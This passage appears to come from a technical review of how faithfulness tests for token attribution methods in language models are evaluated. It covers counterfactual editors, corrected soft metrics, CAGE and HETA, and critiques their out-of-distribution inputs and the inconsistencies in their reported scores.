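Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also fill the gaps with a language model, but they specify which label the new text should have, so nothing leads this model, the editor, to restore a word that supports the old label. They trained it on labelled texts with a random 5% to 50% of the tokens hidden. Each training example contains the masked text, its label, a marker that introduces the rewrite, and the complete text. For example, the editor receives "a clear sense of purpose" with words such as "sense" and "purpose" hidden, followed by the label "positive", and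 learns to write out the original phrase.

The test uses the editor on the model under study, which they call the predictor:

1. Compute an attribution for the predictor's preference for the target over the foil, and mask the top 10% of tokens.
2. Give the editor the masked text with the foil as its label, and let it write a complete text.
3. Run the predictor on the new text. If the prediction has flipped, record the share of tokens masked.
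4. If not, mask a further 10% and return to step 2. Stop at 50%.

On this measure, an attribution is better if it needs less masking on average. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used two versions of Gemma-2b, a model with about two billion parameters, as predictors. They fine-tuned one for each classification task and used the other, which was already trained to follow instructions, without further training. They built three editors, two from Pythia models of different sizes and one from GPT-J, and tested 200 texts each from SST-2, IMDB and AG-News.

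The method has still been tested only on classification, not on tasks with longer answers. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh leave translation and question answering for later work, and note that generating counterfactuals for long texts takes a lot of computation.

### Measuring how strange the altered texts are

Unlike most work on this problem, the study checks whether the altered texts are in distribution. It measures their negative log-likelihood, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. The threshold for each predictor is the 99th percentile among 200 original texts, so about 1% of the originals exceed it. The table gives the percentage of altered SST-2 texts above the threshold, averaged over masking levels from 10% to 50%. The fine-tuned column gives the range over the same three attributions as the other columns. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model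 to the predictor's outputs for altered texts.

| Replacement | Fine-tuned predictor | Instruction-tuned: gradient | Instruction-tuned: leave-one-out | Instruction-tuned: KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor (Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters) | 0.7–1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Editor (Pythia, 2.8 billion) | 0.4–0.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Editor (GPT-J, 6 billion) | 0.7–2.0 | 8.3 | 10.9 | 6.4 |
| Nothing in its place | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
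| Blocked attention | 0.0–0.1 | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Mask token | 0.0–0.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |

For the instruction-tuned model, the editors' texts are far less unusual than any others, as measured by negative log-likelihood. But this measure probably exaggerates the difference for some replacements. A mask token is improbable, so it raises the negative log-likelihood regardless of how it affects the prediction. Blocking attention gives the model less context for predicting each following word, so the negative log-likelihood would rise even if the model handled the gaps perfectly.

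The results for plain deletion matter most for comparing attributions. When Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh deleted the words that the gradient ranked highest, 19.9% of the texts exceeded the threshold, compared with 81.4% for KernelSHAP. These percentages don't measure the effect on the predicted label, but they give reason to doubt that unfamiliar input affects every attribution's score equally.

For the fine-tuned model, almost no altered reviews exceed the threshold, whatever the replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes the predictor resilient to altered input, citing a finding by Sishuo Chen and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuned models are less sensitive to changes in style. But with mask tokens, 0.0% of reviews exceeded the threshold for two of the three attributions, compared with 1% of ordinary reviews, even though a review full of mask tokens is no more natural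 than an intact one. Fine-tuning may instead have made the negative log-likelihood useless for detecting unusual texts. These inputs are still out-of-distribution by the definition of Hase and colleagues.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also checked whether different replacements lead to the same ranking of attributions. For the fine-tuned model, the rankings from all seven replacements in the table correlated strongly. For the instruction-tuned model, only the rankings from the three editors agreed well with one another. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute the disagreement among the rest to out-of-distribution inputs, which is consistent with the table. But the editors all learned the same task from the same data, so their rankings could also agree because the editors share biases.

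### What the editor contributes to the score

The table shows results on SST-2 with the smaller Pythia editor. "Masked" is the average percentage of tokens masked, counting a text as 50% if its prediction never flipped. "Flipped" is the percentage of texts whose prediction flipped.

| Attribution | Fine-tuned: masked | Fine-tuned: flipped | Instruction-tuned: masked | Instruction-tuned: flipped |
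|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 33.5 | 67.5 | 41.4 | 34.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 56.5 | 40.8 | 29.5 |
| Input × gradient | 40.5 | 32.0 | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 22.0 | 43.6 | 28.0 |
| Random | 44.6 | 22.5 | 44.8 | 21.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 18.5 | 44.7 | 23.5 |

On the fine-tuned model, the gradient and leave-one-out are clearly better than random choice, while KernelSHAP and integrated gradients are not. Integrated gradients may have done poorly because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps between the baseline and the input. On the instruction-tuned model, all the scores are close to random. They conclude that attributions generally work less well on models without task-specific training, but the differences may also be smaller because this model's predictions are harder for the editor to change.

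The averages say little about how much text had to change in the successful cases. For the gradient on the fine-tuned model, 32.5% of the texts never flipped and count as 50%. The remaining texts must therefore have flipped with an average of 25.6% masked. The same calculation for random choice gives 26.0%. Almost the whole difference between 33.5 and 44.6 comes from how often the prediction flipped at all. (The few texts that flip after random masking are probably the easiest ones, so 26.0% may flatter random choice.)

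The two measures can also disagree. On IMDB, with the instruction-tuned model and the GPT-J editor, random choice flipped 55.5% of predictions and leave-one-out flipped 46.0%, but leave-one-out had the better average (43.8 against 45.8). On AG-News, with the same model and editor, the published figures are inconsistent. Random choice flipped 17% of predictions, so its average cannot be below about 43%, but the paper's table gives 39.2%. The results with the other two editors support the paper's conclusion that no attribution consistently beat random choice on AG-News with the instruction-tuned model.

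In the random row, the editor flipped about a fifth of the predictions on SST-2 by filling randomly chosen gaps. The test replaces the masked words with text written to support the foil, so a flip can come from the new words as much as from the loss of the old ones. Suppose an attribution ranks "mostly" first in the film review. The editor could write "an intermittently pleasing but wonderfully routine effort", and the prediction might flip because of "wonderfully" even if the predictor had ignored "mostly". An attribution can therefore score well by picking positions where a strong word fits, while one that picks articles and prepositions gives the editor little room to change the prediction, whether or not the predictor relies on those words.

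Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge a related risk that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the predictor. In the newsgroup example, an editor trained on the same posts would have learned that "Posting" goes with atheism. To turn a Christian post into an atheist one, it could write "Posting" into almost any gap. Every attribution would then flip the prediction at the first step, so the test could not distinguish between them.

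Comparing each attribution with a random choice of words removes part of the editor's contribution, but attributions that select positions where strong words fit still have an advantage. A stricter baseline would choose random words with the same parts of speech. The editor largely solves the problem of unnatural text, at least for the instruction-tuned model. However, the test measures how easily someone could change the prediction by rewriting the selected words, which is related to how much the model relied on them but not the same.

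### Soft metrics for generated text

Another approach is to hide words only partly, as the soft metrics of Zhao and Aletras do for classifiers. Zhao and Shan (2024) adapted these metrics to text generation. Since there is no class whose probability could drop, they compare the next-token probabilities before and after the change using the Hellinger distance. If $p_i$ and $p'_i$ are the two probabilities of token $i$ in a vocabulary of $v$ tokens, the distance is

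$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{v}\left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{p'_i}\right)^2\right]^{1/2}$$

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they have no token in common. With only two possible tokens, a change from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5 gives a distance of about 0.33. The distance doesn't show whether a change made the model more or less confident in its answer.

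Let $\Delta_0$ be the distance caused by an input of zeros. Let $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ be the distance when each token survives with a probability equal to its attribution score $s_i$, and $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ the distance when it survives with probability $1-s_i$. Huang and Chan give the two metrics as

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

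Soft-NS corresponds to sufficiency and Soft-NC to comprehensiveness, and higher scores are better for both. In Huang and Chan's notation, one random draw keeps or zeroes a token's whole embedding, whereas Zhao and Aletras made a separate draw for every entry of the embedding. With one draw per token, each altered prompt is an ordinary deletion that uses zero vectors, and only the choice of tokens is random. Averaging over many such prompts does not bring any of them closer to the model's training distribution.

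Huang and Chan's main objection is that Soft-NS rewards attributions for keeping more of the prompt. The expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the attribution scores, so an attribution with higher scores does better for that reason alone. On IMDB with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept an average of 80 words per review, while Value Zeroing, which scores each token by the effect of zeroing its representation inside the model, kept 8.

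### Keeping the same amount of text

Their correction first brings all attributions to the same average. Each score $s_i$ becomes $s_i^{\alpha}$, and a numerical search finds the exponent $\alpha$ for which

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens and $\pi$ the share to keep. An exponent below 1 raises the scores and an exponent above 1 lowers them, and the order stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat this for 19 values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, average 15 random draws at each value, and report the area under the resulting curve. They call the corrected metrics π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

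In the earlier example, one attribution gives three words scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The first keeps 1.4 words on average and the second 0.7. If the target is 1.4 words, the first set needs no change, while the second needs an exponent of about 0.5, which turns its scores into 0.63, 0.45 and 0.32. This correction removes the difference in the expected number of words kept, but it introduces a smaller difference in the words' relative importance, which was identical in the two original attributions. The top word is now four times as likely to survive as the bottom word in the first set, but only twice as likely in the second.

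It can also fail for very sparse attributions, because a score of zero stays zero for any positive exponent. An attribution that gives zero to half of the words can therefore never keep more than half of them.

The effect on the ranking is large. The table gives the original and corrected sufficiency scores for Llama on IMDB. The last two columns can be compared only by how they rank the methods, because the corrected score is an area under a curve. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own attribution method, which combines gradients with the similarity scores used to compute attention weights.

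| Attribution | Expected words kept | Soft-NS | π-Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLift | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Input × gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Under the corrected metric, random scores fall from second place to last, and the two methods originally ranked lowest rise to the top. The uncorrected metric had ranked random scores above attention. This is strong evidence that original Soft-NS scores are not comparable between attributions with different averages.

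### Random scores under the corrected metrics

The correction works less well for comprehensiveness (π-Soft-NC) than for sufficiency (π-Soft-NS). Random scores had the lowest average π-Soft-NS of all nine methods on both Llama and Mistral. But on Llama, their average π-Soft-NC (0.779) was higher than that of attention (0.768), Value Zeroing (0.766) and ReAGent (0.761), a method by Zhao and Shan that replaces words with suggestions from RoBERTa. With Mistral on SST-2, random scores had the best π-Soft-NC of any method. Huang and Chan's claim that random scores do poorly under their metrics is true only of π-Soft-NS.

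They also ran an older deletion test, which removes 5% of the tokens at a time and records how often the predicted class changes. Averaged over three classification datasets with Llama, random scores came last, both when important words were removed first and when they were added back first. So at least in this comparison, the older test separated real attributions from random ones better than π-Soft-NC did.

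BoolQ strongly affects the averages. With Llama, π-Soft-NC on BoolQ ranged from 1.557 to 2.398, which means that prompts with some tokens zeroed moved the output further than an all-zero prompt did. Grad-ELLM has the best overall average on Llama (0.919), largely because of its 2.398 on BoolQ. Over the other four datasets, it averages about 0.550 and comes fourth, behind Value Zeroing (0.568), attention (0.567) and DeepLift (0.552). Huang and Chan also used these same metrics to choose the number of layers in Grad-ELLM separately for each dataset and model, which gave their method an advantage over the others.

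Changing a token in a Transformer also changes how much attention the model gives to the other tokens. In a second version of the experiment, Huang and Chan prevented this by reusing the intact prompt's attention weights for the altered prompts. Llama's high π-Soft-NC scores on BoolQ then all fell to between 0.57 and 0.71, and random scores dropped to eighth of nine in the average. Much of the extreme response to zeroed tokens therefore seems to come from shifts in attention rather than from the loss of the words' content.

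It is still unclear which version is more faithful. A model's attention shifts as part of its response to an unusual prompt, and fixing the attention weights prevents those shifts from distorting the score. But a model never normally applies one text's attention pattern to another, so fixing the weights creates an unusual state inside the model instead. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to artificial attention weights applies here too.

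Huang and Chan do not test whether the altered prompts are in distribution, and they list the difference from natural text as a limitation. Their correction addresses a separate problem by letting two attributions keep the same number of tokens, but the resulting prompts can still differ in how much they resemble natural text.

### Tracing an answer through the model's own reasoning

Recent papers that propose new attribution methods mostly use these tests as they find them. Walker and Ewetz study answers that the model reaches in several written steps. Existing methods often add up the direct influence of each part of the prompt on the answer and ignore its influence through the intermediate steps. Their method, CAGE, builds a graph of all these influences. The weight from one sentence to a later one is the attribution score, with negative scores set to zero and the incoming weights of each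 generated sentence scaled to sum to one. If $A$ is the matrix of these weights and $I$ the identity matrix, the total influence along all paths is

$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Suppose the model writes one intermediate sentence, which depends 0.8 on the first prompt sentence and 0.2 on the second. The answer depends 0.7 on the intermediate sentence and 0.3 directly on the second prompt sentence. The direct method gives the first prompt sentence no credit. CAGE gives the first prompt sentence 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the second 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44.

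To test faithfulness, Walker and Ewetz replaced sentences of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, in order of attribution, and recorded the probability of the original output. A smaller area under this probability curve indicates a more faithful attribution. They applied CAGE to five existing attributions on Llama and Qwen models. In all 80 comparisons in the main results, CAGE had a smaller area than the direct method, by an average of 16% on arithmetic problems and 11% on the other two tasks.

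The main results include no check of whether prompts with end-of-sequence tokens in the middle are in distribution, and no random order for comparison. One of the five attributions replaces a sentence with the same tokens and measures the drop in the output's log-probability, so it is nearly the same as the test. This matters less for CAGE's main claim, because each comparison uses the same underlying attribution with and without the graph. The consistent gains suggest that the indirect influences help predict the effect of removing sentences, but they are weaker evidence of which of the five attributions is best.

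A test that involves no deletion helps to judge this. Walker and Ewetz inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of the arithmetic problems, then counted how many of the real sentences received roughly an equal share of the attribution. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. But the underlying attributions ranked differently than in the deletion test. On the larger Qwen model, with CAGE applied to both, integrated gradients covered 58% of the real sentences, while the attribution that uses end-of-sequence tokens covered 43%. In the deletion test, integrated gradients scored worse (0.196 against 0.154).

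The shared replacement could explain part of that reversal but not all of it, because ReAGent fills gaps with words from a language model and showed the same pattern (44% and 0.149). Methods that alter the prompt may do better on deletion tests in general, or equal shares may be the wrong standard for the coverage test, since a model doesn't have to rely equally on every sentence of a problem.

### Scores outside their possible range

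*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses the uncorrected soft metrics to evaluate a more elaborate attribution method. HETA combines three quantities for each token: how much information can flow from the token to the output through the attention layers, how strongly the output curves as the token's embedding changes (the second derivatives), and how much the next-token distribution changes when the token is masked. It multiplies the first by a weighted sum of the other two.

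Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA did much better than nine other methods with GPT-J on LongRA, a test of word associations across distracting sentences. HETA scored 10.3 on Soft-NC and 2.31 on Soft-NS, while the best of the other methods scored 2.05 and 0.50. But under Huang and Chan's definitions, Soft-NS always lies between 0 and 1, and Soft-NC cannot be negative because it is a ratio of two distances. Pramanik and colleagues also report a Soft-NC of −1.48 for one of the other methods. They must have rescaled the scores or used a different formula, so their figures are not comparable with Huang and Chan's.

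They also don't control how much text each attribution keeps. In Huang and Chan's experiment on IMDB with Llama, Grad-ELLM's original Soft-NC score was more than double that of any other method (0.013 against 0.006). After the correction, it scored 0.437 and attention scored 0.433. HETA's lead could shrink in the same way. One of HETA's three parts also measures the effect of masking a token, which is close to what Soft-NC measures. The main evaluation doesn't test whether the masked prompts are in distribution.

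Pramanik and colleagues add a test in which the relevant evidence is known. They join a passage from a story to a passage from a science text, ask a question about the science, and check how much of the attribution falls on the words that answer it, as marked by GPT-4o and GPT-5. The score is the share of attribution on the marked words minus the share on the story. All the shares sum to one, so the score should lie between −1 and 1. HETA's reported scores are between 4.25 and 5.10, so they too must be on some other scale.

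The test also depends on the model finding the answer in the prompt. In their example, the science passage explains that photosynthesis occurs mainly in a plant's leaves, and the question is where it occurs. A large model could answer "leaves" from memory. An attribution that gives little weight to the passage might then be faithful but would get a low score, while one that highlights the passage would be plausible. Researchers could ask each question again without its passage to find the answers the model already knows, then drop those examples.

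### Making the replacement part of pretraining

Steerling-8B, the model by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, learned to handle masks during pretraining. An evaluator could therefore hide words with its mask token, without searching for a harmless replacement or using an editor, zero vectors or end-of-sequence markers. This does not help someone who wants to explain an existing Llama or Qwen model.

Familiar masks would not solve the problem of memory either. If Steerling-8B had learned in pretraining who directed the film with Paige Morgan, it could still answer the question with the director's name masked, and the name would get a low deletion score. Replacing the name with a different one would reveal more. If the prompt named "Susan" as the director and the model's answer changed from 4 letters to 3, the model would have used the prompt. The counterfactual editor does something similar for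 classification, but it chooses new words to produce a particular label, while the evaluator would choose one to test a particular piece of evidence.
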